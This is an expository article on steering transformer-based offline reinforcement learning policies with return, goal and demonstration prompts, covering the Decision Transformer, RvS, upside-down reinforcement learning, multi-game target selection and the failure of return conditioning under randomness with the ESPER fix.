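# Steering transformer decision policies with goal and value prompts, compared with hand-written prompts

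## Policies as sequence models, and the kinds of prompt they take

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents which act repeatedly in an environment and receive numerical rewards for the results. Researchers typically train an agent to collect as much reward as possible, and the finished agent has one way of behaving. Since about 2019, some researchers have instead trained a model to imitate recorded behaviour of every quality, with an extra input that describes the result of each piece of behaviour. Since 2021 the model has often been a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. After training, a user can set the extra input to the result they want, such as a score, a place to reach or a sentence of instructions. The input then works as a prompt, which the user can change to alter what the agent does without retraining it.

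### The vocabulary, on a small grid

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) teaches the basic algorithms on a grid of squares, where the agent can move one square up, down, left or right. A few exit squares end the episode and carry a reward of 0. Every other square carries −1, so the agent loses one point for each move on the way to an exit.

The agent's *state*, written s, is the square it occupies, and its *action*, a, is the move it makes. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. If each move has a reward of −1, an agent that needs seven moves to reach an exit has a return of −7. The *return-to-go* counts only the rewards still to come, so after three of those moves it is −4. Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them up. A *trajectory* is the full record of an episode, with its states, actions and rewards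 in order. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

The *advantage* of an action, which matters later, is how much better the action is than what the agent normally does from the same state. Suppose an agent following its usual policy from some square needs eight more moves on average, so the value of that square, V(s), is −8. If the agent instead steps right and then returns to its usual policy, it needs six moves in total on average, so the value of stepping right, Q(s, a), is −6. The advantage of stepping right is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = +2, a saving of two moves on average.

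An agent on a grid can learn by trial and error without doing harm, but this is often impossible elsewhere. As Bista (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a robot cannot safely crash thousands of times, and a network controller cannot overload a live network to find a better routing policy. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent instead learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and never acts in the environment during training. According to Bista, the main danger is actions that the records barely cover. Conventional methods estimate the return each action would bring. For an unfamiliar action the estimate may be badly wrong, and an offline agent cannot check it by trying the action.

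*Behaviour cloning* avoids the problem by not estimating returns. It uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the action that followed each recorded state. Its weakness is that the model also copies the faults in the recorded behaviour. If half of the recorded routes head straight for an exit and the other half wander, the cloned policy reproduces that mixture.

### The recipe: label, imitate, choose

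Outcome conditioning keeps the supervised training of behaviour cloning and adds one input. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) placed a wide range of methods in a common three-step framework.

1. For each recorded action, look at what happened afterwards in the same trajectory and summarise it as an outcome, z.
2. Train a policy π(a | s, z) to predict the recorded action from the state and the outcome. In symbols, adjust the model to maximise the sum of log π(aₜ | sₜ, z) over all trajectories and all time steps t.
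3. At test time, choose a value of z and let the policy act on it.

The outcome can be any property of the rest of the trajectory. Emmons and colleagues studied two such properties, a state drawn at random from those the agent visited later and the average reward over the remaining steps. When the outcome is the return, the method is called *return-conditioned supervised learning*. The training objective does not favour high returns over low ones. The preference for good behaviour enters only in the last step, when somebody picks z.

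*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a small environment. In state s₀, the agent can take action a₁, which earns 2 points and leads to s₁, or a₂, which earns 1 point and ends the episode. The only action in s₁ is a₃, which loses 1 point and ends the episode. The policy is conditioned on a desired return and the number of steps in which to obtain it. It can be written in full as a table of four rows.

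| State | Desired return | Number of steps | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 1 | a₁ |
| s₀ | 1 | 1 | a₂ |
| s₀ | 1 | 2 | a₁ |
| s₁ | −1 | 1 | a₃ |

A request for 1 point from s₀ leads to different actions depending on the time allowed. With more data, several actions may fit the same request, and the table becomes a set of frequencies. Take all recorded segments that start in state s, last h steps and earn a total of R; the probability of action a is the share of those segments that began with a:

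π(a | s, R, h) = N(a, s, R, h) / N(s, R, h)

Counting fails in any realistic environment because most combinations of state, return and time never occur in the records. Srivastava and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate the ratio, expecting it to generalise. In their example, an agent that has hit a ball a few times should be able to work out that a higher speed requires a harder hit. As the ratio shows, such a policy learns which actions preceded a given result in the data. When results depend heavily on luck, this is not quite the same as learning which actions cause them.

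### Why poor data become usable

On the grid, a route that wanders for fifteen moves is a bad example of how to leave quickly, but behaviour cloning would copy it anyway. If the route is labelled with its return of −15, it becomes an accurate example of how to leave with that return. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) argue more generally in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* that actions leading to mediocre returns are optimal supervision for a policy that aims for a mediocre return. The same argument applies to goals. An agent that set out for one corner and ended up in another has still shown how to reach the second corner. Labelling a route by its actual outcome is known as *hindsight relabelling*.

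Relabelling also creates more training examples. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, observes that any two moments in a trial define an example, because the record contains the reward the agent earned between them. A single trial of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million examples. One stretch of behaviour can also have several labels. If the agent earned 10 points, the stretch is an example of earning exactly 10 and, with a separate marker in the input, of earning more than 5.

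Relabelling makes poor data correct, but it does not supply behaviour that the records lack. If every recorded route took at least twelve moves, the model can meet a request for a return of −7 only by extrapolating from worse routes to a better one. Kumar and colleagues hoped for this kind of generalisation to higher returns. Emmons and colleagues later found that methods of this family were comparatively weak on the worst data, collected from randomly acting agents, while conventional methods did comparatively well on them.

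### From upside-down reinforcement learning to sequence models

Relabelling goals in hindsight dates to Leslie Kaelbling's work in 1993, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge, but for a long time it only supplemented conventional algorithms. Many doubted that supervised learning alone would be enough, because it requires knowing the right action, whereas a reward only measures how well the chosen action turned out. Andrew Barto and Thomas Dietterich concluded in 2004 that "in general, there is no way" to convert one problem into the other.

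Work in 2019 avoided the objection by changing the goal. Schmidhuber proposed that an agent should learn to carry out commands such as "get so much reward within so much time", with maximum reward as one command among many. The approach is called *upside-down reinforcement learning* because it takes the return as an input and outputs an action, whereas a conventional value function takes an action as input and predicts the return. Commands could also specify a final state.

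Srivastava and colleagues turned the proposal into a working algorithm. Their agent began with random behaviour, trained on the best episodes so far, attempted returns slightly above the average of its most successful episodes, and added the new attempts to its data. The method outperformed conventional algorithms on a visual task built on the video game Doom but did much worse than they did at balancing a double pendulum. In a test after training, on a simulated lunar lander, they requested a range of returns, averaged 100 episodes for each, and found a correlation of about 0.98 between requested and obtained returns. A single trained agent could therefore perform well or badly on demand, although some of their agents failed to produce very low returns.

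Kumar and colleagues developed a closely related method at about the same time. They found that conditioning on the advantage worked better than conditioning on the return, though they acknowledged that the method still performed significantly worse than the best conventional algorithms of the day. Both teams also ran into the same practical difficulty. When Srivastava and colleagues simply joined the command to the description of the state, training gave very inconsistent results. Both teams got better results from networks in which the command multiplies internal signals, which makes the command hard to ignore. Whether a policy uses its condition at all has thus been an open question from the start.

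These agents used small networks and gathered their own data. In 2021 two groups applied the idea to offline data, using a *causal transformer*. A transformer takes a sequence of items, called tokens, and represents each one as a vector. At every layer it updates each vector with a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. A causal mask excludes later positions from the average, so each prediction depends only on what came before. The model is trained to predict the next token. In a language model the tokens are fragments of words. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, instead used the numbers in a trajectory as tokens. A state described by N numbers, an action described by M numbers and one reward give N + M + 1 tokens per time step. Such a model chooses actions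 by continuing the sequence, and *sequence-model policy* refers to any transformer that does so.

This arrangement suits prompts well because every later prediction can draw on whatever is at the front of the sequence. Janner and colleagues steered their model towards a goal by moving the desired final state to the beginning, without changing the architecture. To obtain high rewards, they searched over predicted futures. The other model of that year, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), used no search and put the desired return directly into the sequence.

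Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the transformer contributes to the success of upside-down reinforcement learning. According to the tutorial *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the method has succeeded mostly when combined with transformers on offline data. But Emmons and colleagues matched the transformer results on a broad set of benchmarks with a plain two-layer network, once they had tuned its size and chosen the right kind of outcome to condition on. This suggests that the training recipe matters more than the architecture when the prompt is a single number or goal state. Demonstrations and written instructions differ because they are sequences, which the model must be able to process.

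### Two ways of sorting prompts

The word "prompt" now covers inputs that have little in common, and much confusion comes from conflating two distinctions, one of which concerns the prompt's content. The table below applies the main kinds of prompt to the grid.

| Content | Example on the grid | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Target return | −7, for an exit in seven moves | Value prompt |
| Advantage label | "Better than usual", attached to the next move | Value prompt |
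| Goal | The top-right square, or a set of squares to avoid | Goal prompt |
| Instruction | "Go to the top-right corner and stay off the left edge" | Goal prompt |
| Demonstration | A short stretch of a recorded route on the same grid | Trajectory prompt |

Prompts also differ in who or what produces them. A person may choose the number, goal or demonstration (a *hand-set prompt*) or write the text (a *hand-written prompt*). Alternatively, an algorithm may search for the input that gives the best results while the model's weights stay frozen. This search produces a *learned prompt*, which may consist of numerical vectors (a soft prompt) or readable words (an optimised text prompt). In principle, any content can come from either a person or an algorithm. For example, either can choose a target return.

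The two distinctions are most often confused in the case of the return token. Chen and colleagues describe the desired return as "acting as a prompt for generation", and their model learns during training how actions relate to that token. The token's value must still be set at test time, and if a person sets it, the prompt is hand-set. The success of a return-conditioned policy is therefore no evidence that learned prompts outperform those that people choose. Showing that would require comparisons that hold the model fixed and vary only the origin of the prompt.

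The method of Kumar and colleagues is a borderline case because it set the target for each evaluation automatically. Their algorithm kept a running estimate of the returns or advantages worth aiming for and set the target one standard deviation above the estimate's mean. It fits better with hand-set prompts, because people wrote the rule in advance and the method does not search for the best input to a frozen model.

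All of these methods change only the model's input. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training. Activation steering changes the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing the weights or the input.

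## Asking for a total reward: the Decision Transformer

The Decision Transformer takes the simplest kind of value prompt, a single target return. Chen and colleagues meant it to replace conventional offline reinforcement learning, and they changed existing text-generating transformers as little as possible to build it. Many later return-conditioned policies are variations on their design.

### How the model reads a trajectory

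The model receives a trajectory as a sequence with three tokens per time step:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …, R̂_T, s_T, a_T

R̂ₜ is the return-to-go at step t. The sequence leaves out the rewards themselves because a reward describes the result of an action already taken, and Chen and colleagues wanted the model to choose actions based on future returns, which a user can specify in advance. R̂ₜ and sₜ come before aₜ, so the model can use both to predict aₜ, while the causal mask hides aₜ itself.

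Several operations turn this sequence into a prediction.

1. One linear layer for returns, one for states and one for actions convert each token into a vector of 128 numbers. If the state is an image, a convolutional network takes the place of the linear layer.
2. The model adds a learned vector for the time step. All three tokens of a step share this vector, whereas in a language model every token has its own position.
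3. The transformer processes the last K time steps, which make up 3K tokens. For most of the simulated robots K was 20, and for the video games it was 30 or 50.
4. A final linear layer takes the transformer's output at the position of sₜ and predicts aₜ.

The training loss compares the predicted action with the recorded one. For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, it is the mean squared error. For discrete actions, such as joystick moves, it is the cross-entropy, −log p(aₜ), where p(aₜ) is the probability the model gave to the recorded action. Chen and colleagues also tried training the model to predict states and returns, but this did not improve its performance. The models were tiny compared with language models, with three layers for the robots and six for the games.

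### The loop at test time

During training, every return-to-go is calculated from the recorded rewards. At test time the future rewards are unknown, so the user supplies the desired total instead.

1. The user sets R̂₁ to the target return, and the environment supplies the first state.
2. The model predicts an action and the agent carries it out.
3. The environment supplies a reward rₜ and a new state.
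4. The program subtracts the reward from the target, R̂ₜ₊₁ = R̂ₜ − rₜ, adds the new tokens to the sequence, discards those more than K steps old, and returns to step 2.

Suppose a user requests 10 points and the agent receives 3 points for its first action and 2 for its second.

| Time step | Return-to-go token | Reward received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 − 2 = 5 | … |

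The subtraction keeps the token's meaning the same as in training. In a recorded episode with a return of 10 and opening rewards of 3 and 2, the token values would also be 10, 7, 5. On the grid from the previous section, where each move has a reward of −1, a request for −7 becomes −6 after the first move.

The loop has no other check on progress. If the agent earns nothing for a long time, the token stays at 10 as time runs out, and the model may face a combination of state and request that never appeared in the records.

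### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues illustrated the idea with the problem of finding the shortest path to a goal node. They generated a random directed graph of 20 nodes and recorded 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each, none of them aimed at the goal. The reward was 0 at the goal node and −1 elsewhere, so the return-to-go of a node on a recorded walk was minus the number of steps from there to the goal.

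To request the shortest path, a user would need to know its length in advance. Chen and colleagues avoided this by letting the model generate the return tokens as well as the actions. At each node the model gives a probability for every possible path length k, based on the walks it has seen. The program multiplies this by a preference for short paths,

P(k) ∝ P_model(k) × (T + 1 − k)¹⁰

where T is the maximum length of a walk, here 10. The preference is steep. A path of three steps has a weight of 8¹⁰ and a path of six steps has a weight of 5¹⁰, so the shorter one gains a factor of about 110. A path length to which the model gives zero probability nevertheless remains at zero, however short it is. The program draws a return from the combined distribution, and the model then chooses an action that goes with it.

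The generated paths were close to the optimal lengths and much shorter than the random walks. Many were copies of segments of a single walk, but in 15.8% of cases the model had joined pieces of different walks into a path that appeared nowhere in the data. Researchers call this *stitching*, and it matters because it would allow a policy to outperform every trajectory it learned from. The example is favourable because the graph is small, its transitions involve no chance and the walks cover it well. The target return was also chosen automatically here, whereas Chen and colleagues set it by hand in their other experiments.

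### The results of 2021

The main tests used two sources of recorded behaviour. The first was D4RL, a public collection of trajectories, mostly from simulated robots, on which a score of 100 corresponds to an expert policy. The D4RL figures are averages over three robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker), with three datasets for each. The second source was four Atari video games, where a score of 0 corresponds to random play and 100 to a professional player. The Atari training data were 1% of the experience a conventional agent gathered while learning to play. The main competitor was *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), a conventional offline method that deliberately gives low estimates for actions the data do not cover.

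| Test | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL average | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Each Atari score comes from three training runs, and results vary widely between runs (±97.5 on Breakout). On Qbert, the Decision Transformer scored about a seventh as much as CQL and no more than behaviour cloning, so asking for a high return apparently did not help.

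The Decision Transformer's headline result, its D4RL average, is less impressive than it looks because Chen and colleagues compared it with CQL scores from the original CQL paper, which used an earlier release of the datasets. Emmons and colleagues considered those scores no longer comparable and reran CQL on the corrected release. Their CQL scores average 80.6 on the same nine datasets, above the Decision Transformer's 74.7. The 2021 result therefore shows that supervised learning with a return prompt could come close to a strong conventional method, but not that it was better.

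The Decision Transformer's advantage was clearer when rewards arrived late. In the game Key-to-Door, the agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. It earns a reward at the door only if it picked up the key. After training on 10,000 episodes of random behaviour, the Decision Transformer succeeded in 94.6% of attempts and CQL in 13.3%. Conventional methods such as CQL have to pass information about the reward backwards step by step, and CQL mostly failed to do this over such a distance. The Decision Transformer has the final result in its input from the first step.

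Chen and colleagues obtained a similar result with Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, by altering the data so that the whole reward arrived at the end of the episode. On the best of three datasets, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's fell from 107.6 to 107.3. With the reward delayed, the return-to-go token stays constant until the episode ends, so on this task, at least, the agent did not need the token to decrease along the way.

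### Is it only imitating the best episodes?

A model prompted with a high return could simply be imitating the high-return episodes in its training data. If so, a user could discard the poor episodes and apply ordinary behaviour cloning to the rest. Chen and colleagues tested this by cloning only the 10%, 25% or 40% of the data with the highest episode returns.

On eight of the robot datasets, cloning the best 10% of the data did as well as the Decision Transformer. The paper gives averages of 56.7 for cloning and 56.1 for the Decision Transformer, although its individual scores for the Decision Transformer average only 54.9. Cloning more of the data did worse, with averages of 52.7 for the best 25%, 49.4 for the best 40% and 39.5 for all of it. In Key-to-Door, cloning only the successful episodes gave 95.1%, slightly more than the Decision Transformer. On these tasks, the return prompt thus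 seems to have worked mainly by filtering out the weaker episodes.

The Atari results were different. On Breakout, cloning the best 10% scored 28.5, cloning the best 40% scored 108.2 and the Decision Transformer scored 267.5. On Pong, the three scores were 2.5, 72.7 and 106.1. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the small amount of data, because filtering leaves too little to learn from. They argue that a conditioned model can learn how the game works from the poor episodes and still be prompted for a high score.

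"Decision Transformer" also points out that filtering is not a realistic method, because the only way to find the best percentage of the data to keep is to try several in the environment. This is fair, but the paper's own method has a similar problem, since somebody has to find a good target return.

### Varying the request

A return prompt is only useful for control if different requests produce different results. Chen and colleagues tested a trained model with a wide range of targets and measured the average return for each. The returns were highly correlated with the requests on every task, and matched them almost exactly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, a submarine game, requests above the highest return in the data were still useful. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model can sometimes extrapolate, though they did not find this on every task. The Seaquest scores were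 also only about 2.5% of a professional player's, so the model extrapolated from poor play to play that was slightly better but still poor.

Emmons and colleagues ran a similar test on Walker, but the returns did not closely match the requests. Their policy, the two-layer network described in the previous section, achieved only two levels of return, whatever the request. A request for 100 led to a return of 70, and a request for 110 led to 105.

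The data probably account for much of the difference. Chen and colleagues used the *medium-replay* dataset, which records an agent's training from the start until it reaches a moderate level, and so contains a wide range of returns. Emmons and colleagues used the *medium-expert* dataset, which combines the behaviour of a mediocre policy and an expert policy, and their network imitated one or the other. The two studies also used different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, but it does suggest that a return prompt can adjust performance gradually only where the data cover the full range of returns. Elsewhere, performance tends to jump between levels as the requested return changes, and the user cannot tell in advance which requested return will trigger the jump.

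High correlation is also a weaker property than it sounds. If requests for 20, 40 and 60 points produced 10, 20 and 30, the correlation would be perfect, yet the agent would always deliver half of what the user wanted. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024), Tanaka and colleagues therefore measured the average absolute difference between the target and the return achieved,

E[ | R_target − Σₜ rₜ | ]

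They argue that the original design cannot make the two match. The reasons include luck and gaps in the data, which the next section covers.

### A simpler network, and goals instead of returns

Emmons and colleagues asked how much of the Decision Transformer's performance depended on the transformer. Their network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and received only the current state and the desired outcome. On twelve robot datasets from D4RL, it averaged 54.7, compared with 57.0 for the Decision Transformer and 63.0 for CQL. Cloning the best 10% of trajectories averaged 56.2, so neither the transformer nor the return condition improved much on simple filtering.

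This conclusion may not extend to video games, which Emmons and colleagues did not test. When Chen and colleagues limited the Decision Transformer to a single time step, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. They suggest that a longer history helps the model identify which of the many policies in the data it is continuing.

The choice between a goal and a return mattered much more than the architecture. Emmons and colleagues trained the same network on two more groups of tasks, conditioning it either on a goal or on a return. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must walk to a particular place in a maze. In Franka Kitchen, a robot arm must complete several household tasks, such as opening a microwave and flipping a switch. The scores are averages over six AntMaze datasets and three Franka Kitchen datasets.

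| Method | AntMaze | Franka Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network with a goal | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| Two-layer network with a return | 25.6 | 1.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 19.8 | not tested |
| Behaviour cloning, all data | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| Behaviour cloning, best data only | 41.4 | 36.7 |

The gap was widest in the medium-sized mazes, where the network scored 58.1 and 67.3 with a goal but 4.5 and 7.7 with a return. Emmons and colleagues speculate that the spatial information in a goal helps the network to generalise. Hindsight relabelling probably helps as well. Few of the recorded routes succeed, so most have a return of 0, and conditioning on return cannot distinguish between them. When goals are the labels, each route is an example of how to reach every place it passed through.

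An unsuitable value prompt can be much worse than none. In the kitchen results, behaviour cloning with no condition scored 51.5, and adding a return condition reduced the score to 1.0. The goal condition improved on plain cloning by only 2.5 points.

Goals had an advantage in this comparison because the designers had to know what the reward was for in order to choose them. They gave the network the target's location in the maze, or a state with every kitchen task complete. A return-conditioned policy needs only the recorded rewards. For the walking and hopping robots, Emmons and colleagues found no clear way to express good performance as a goal, so they used only returns.

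### Choosing the number by hand

In most of these experiments, a person chose the target. Choosing it resembles prompt engineering for language models, in which a user tries several wordings and keeps the one that works best. The appendix to the Decision Transformer paper lists the targets Chen and colleagues settled on.

| Task | Target return | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 90 | About the best return in the data |
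| Pong | 20 | About the best return in the data |
| Qbert | 2,500 | About five times the best return in the data |
| Seaquest | 1,450 | About five times the best return in the data |
| Hopper | 3,600 | Expert performance |
| Walker | 5,000 | Expert performance |
| HalfCheetah | 6,000 | About half of expert performance |

For the Atari games, the team tried one, three and five times the best return in the data. For the robots, they based the target on expert performance without searching over other values, but halved it for HalfCheetah because its datasets contained relatively low returns. Each of these decisions used knowledge that the model did not have. On Qbert and Seaquest, the requested return was also far beyond anything in the data, so it worked more like an instruction to do as well as possible than a literal description of the expected result.

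Emmons and colleagues likewise tuned the target for each task. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, their targets ranged from 40 for the weakest datasets to 110 for those with expert data. Their Walker test shows that raising the target from 100 to 110 can increase the return by half. They describe choosing the target in a truly offline setting as an important problem for future work. Trying out targets means running the agent in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

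### Letting the model propose a target

Hand-set targets become impractical when one model handles many tasks with different scoring systems. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a single 200-million-parameter model on 41 Atari games. The training data contained 4.1 billion steps, recorded at every stage of a conventional agent's training, from beginner to expert.

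Their main change was to the order of the tokens. The observation now comes before the return, so the model learns to predict how many points are likely to follow from the current screen. Chen and colleagues had already found in Key-to-Door that a transformer can make such predictions, and that its estimate of success changes when the agent picks up the key or leaves it behind. But predicting a typical return is not enough, because most players in the data were not experts. Lee and colleagues therefore favour high returns when they sample the target:

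log P(R | expert, …) = log P_model(R | …) + κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) + constant

They convert all returns to whole numbers between R_low = −20 and R_high = 100 and set κ to 10. Suppose the model assigns a return of 20 ten times the probability of a return of 60. The 40-point difference adds 10 × 40/120 ≈ 3.3 to the log-odds of 60 over 20, which multiplies the odds by about 28. The program is then about 2.8 times as likely to request 60 as 20. For a return of 100, the odds over 20 are multiplied by about 790, but if the model assigns 100 a probability a million times lower, the program will almost never request it. The resulting targets are high but plausible. The program draws a new target at every step, so it does not need to subtract rewards from an initial request.

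With this procedure, the model reached 126% of human performance across the games, measured by the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. The players in the training data averaged 101% on the same measure. The model outperformed a behaviour-cloning transformer of the same size in 31 of the 41 games. Among smaller models, Lee and colleagues found that a return-conditioned model trained on all the data did better than a cloning model trained on the best 10% of trajectories. This agrees with the 2021 Atari results and contrasts with the robot results.

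The exact form of the preference seems to matter little, since an alternative that drew 128 returns from the model's own prediction and used the highest worked about as well. Lee and colleagues trained the largest model only once because training took so long. They compared an automatic target with no target but did not test the same model with a carefully chosen target for each game, so the experiment does not show that the automatic method chooses targets better than a skilled person.

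### Letting the data correct the target

The formula of Lee and colleagues still relies on the human assumption that in every game the chance that play is expert rises exponentially with the return, up to the same maximum of 100. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, point out that many games have no recorded episode with a return near 100. They found that the formula could select targets between 60 and 100 in games whose records contained no such returns, which gave the transformer an input unlike any in its training.

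Their method leaves the trained model unchanged and alters only how the program picks the target. It has two parts.

The first part replaces the assumed curve with a count. For each game, Tatematsu and Wachi treat the last 10% of the recorded episodes as expert play, reasoning that the agent was best at the end of its training. Then, for each return, they calculate what share of the episodes with that return were expert. If 40 episodes had a return of 30 and 20 of them came from the final tenth, the share is one half. The data provide no support for a return that no episode achieved.

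The second part corrects the model's predictions of return, which can be quite wrong when one model covers many games. During the first 20 steps of an episode, the program compares the predicted returns with those in the records. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and adds one to get α. From then on, the model's prediction has a weight of 1/α and the frequency of each return in the records has a weight of 1 − 1/α. If the divergence is 1, each has a weight of one half.

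On 39 games, the interquartile mean rose 28%, from 1.35 to 1.73 times human performance. Scores improved by more than 10% in 14 games and fell by more than 10% in four. The score on Krull rose from 1.0 to 6.3 times human performance, while the score on Frostbite fell from 0.50 to 0.19. Most of the gain in the mean came from the count, which raised it to 1.61 on its own. The correction alone raised it only to 1.37.

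This is unusually direct evidence that the choice of prompt matters, because Tatematsu and Wachi used the same published weights for both methods and changed only the rule for setting the target. The size of the gain also suggests that the earlier targets left much of the model's ability unused. Both rules were automatic, so this experiment has no hand-set target either. Although the method is called an optimizer, it calculates a target from statistics rather than searching for the best one. It also needs expert episodes for each game, and Tatematsu and Wachi acknowledge that these may be missing and that their definition of expert play is debatable.

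Other researchers train a separate part of the system to supply the target. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes two examples. The Autotuned Decision Transformer takes its targets from value estimates learned with a conventional offline algorithm. Reinformer predicts a high return that is still realistic in the current state. It does this with expectile regression, a form of curve fitting that can be set to estimate the upper part of a range instead of its middle. Both methods also include other improvements, so it is unclear from their overall scores how much the choice of target contributed.

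## Why an agent may not deliver the reward it is asked for

A better rule for choosing the target helps only if some target leads to the behaviour the user wants. Sometimes none does, even with unlimited data and perfect training. An exact formula for what a return-conditioned policy learns shows when this happens.

### What a perfectly trained policy does

With enough data and a large enough network, a return-conditioned policy reproduces the true frequencies in the records: of all the visits to state s that went on to earn a return of R, it learns what share began with action a. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues use Bayes' rule to rewrite this share as

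π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Here β(a | s) is the probability that the recorded agents chose a in state s, P(R | s, a) is the probability that they earned R after doing so, and P(R | s) is the probability that they earned R from s overall. Suppose they went left half the time and right half the time, and earned R after 30% of their left moves and 10% of their right moves. Overall they earned R 20% of the time, so a request for R raises the probability of going left to 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.75. The request shifts the recorded behaviour towards actions that preceded R more often than average, but does not replace it.

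The formula points to three ways a request can fail. First, P(R | s, a) includes returns that came from luck as well as those that came from good actions, without separating them. Second, dividing by P(R | s) is impossible if no recorded agent ever got R from s, and a network can only estimate the result poorly if few did. Third, P(R | s, a) depends on what the recorded agents did after action a, so a promising action looks bad if they always followed it with poor ones.

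### When a high return was luck

Suppose an agent can choose a safe action, which always pays 1, or a gamble, which pays 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth only 0.5 on average. If the data contain both choices equally often, a request for 5 gives

π(gamble | 5) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

because nobody ever earned 5 by playing safe. The same calculation for the other recorded returns gives the full picture.

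| Return requested | Action chosen | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Gamble | 0.5 |
| 1 | Safe action | 1 |
| 0 | Gamble | 0.5 |

The highest and lowest requests produce identical behaviour. More data would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact probabilities. Cloning only the best episodes would not help either, because all the episodes that earned 5 are gambles.

In the previous example, a user who knew about the problem could ask for 1. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a case with returns of 0 or 1 in which no request makes the policy reliably choose the good action. The good action returns 1 with probability 0.9 but makes up only 10% of the data, while the bad action returns 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the other 90%. Returns of 1 are therefore as common in the data after the good action (0.1 × 0.9) as after the bad one (0.9 × 0.1), so a policy asked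 for 1 chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5. A policy asked for 0 does worse, choosing the good action only about 1% of the time. Always choosing the good action would average 0.9.

This problem doesn't show up on the standard benchmarks because simulated robots and Atari games involve little or no chance, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck*. They built three tasks in which chance matters.

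- In the gambling task, one action always pays 1, and two others are gambles that lose on average. The data come from random choices.
- In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the data come from a nearly optimal player and half from a player who only ever drops pieces into that column and hopes for the mistake. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.
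- In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, the player merges equal tiles while new ones appear at random, and earns 1 for making a tile of value 128. The data mix expert and random play.

The table shows each method's best average reward over three training runs. ESPER is the fix Paster and colleagues propose, and CQL is the conventional offline method from the previous section.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
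|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is uncertain. The paper's table lists 0.80, but its text puts the limit at 0.2, and a plain network conditioned on returns scored 0.24. The results on the other two tasks are clearer. In the gambling task, the Decision Transformer earned a negative reward, although one action guaranteed a reward of 1. In the game 2048, it did not improve when the data increased from 5% to 100% of 5 million steps, as the formula predicts.

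### Removing luck from the label

Paster and colleagues also label behaviour and imitate it, but they use a different label. Their three-phase method, ESPER (environment-stochasticity-independent representations), replaces the return of a single episode with the average return of similar behaviour.

1. *Cluster the trajectories.* One network reads each trajectory and assigns it to a cluster, I. A second network uses the cluster to predict the agent's actions, and a third uses it to predict the next state. The clustering network is trained to help the action predictor and to hinder the state predictor.
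2. *Average the returns.* Another network estimates the average return of the trajectories in each cluster.
3. *Imitate.* An ordinary policy learns to predict the recorded actions given this average, and the user later requests an average.

In the first phase, the clustering network minimises

−β_act log p(aₜ | sₜ, I) + β_adv log p(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ, I)

where β_act and β_adv set the balance between the two aims. The second term grows when the cluster reveals something about the next state that the past does not, which can only be the result of chance. That term alone would favour putting every trajectory in one cluster. The first term prevents this, because a useful cluster must say something about how the agent behaved.

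Suppose that winning the gamble in the earlier example leads to a visibly different state from losing it. A separate cluster for lucky gambles would reveal that state in advance, so the training loss discourages it. All gambles then share a cluster with an average of 0.5, and the safe actions have a cluster with an average of 1, so the better action now has the highest label.

ESPER also brought the agents' average return closer to the requested return. On request, they could earn averages from −5 to 1 in the gambling task and reliably win or lose in Connect Four. In 2048, the user could set the winning rate anywhere between about 30% and 80%. On the largely deterministic robot benchmarks, ESPER performed about as well as the Decision Transformer, which makes sense because there is little luck to average out.

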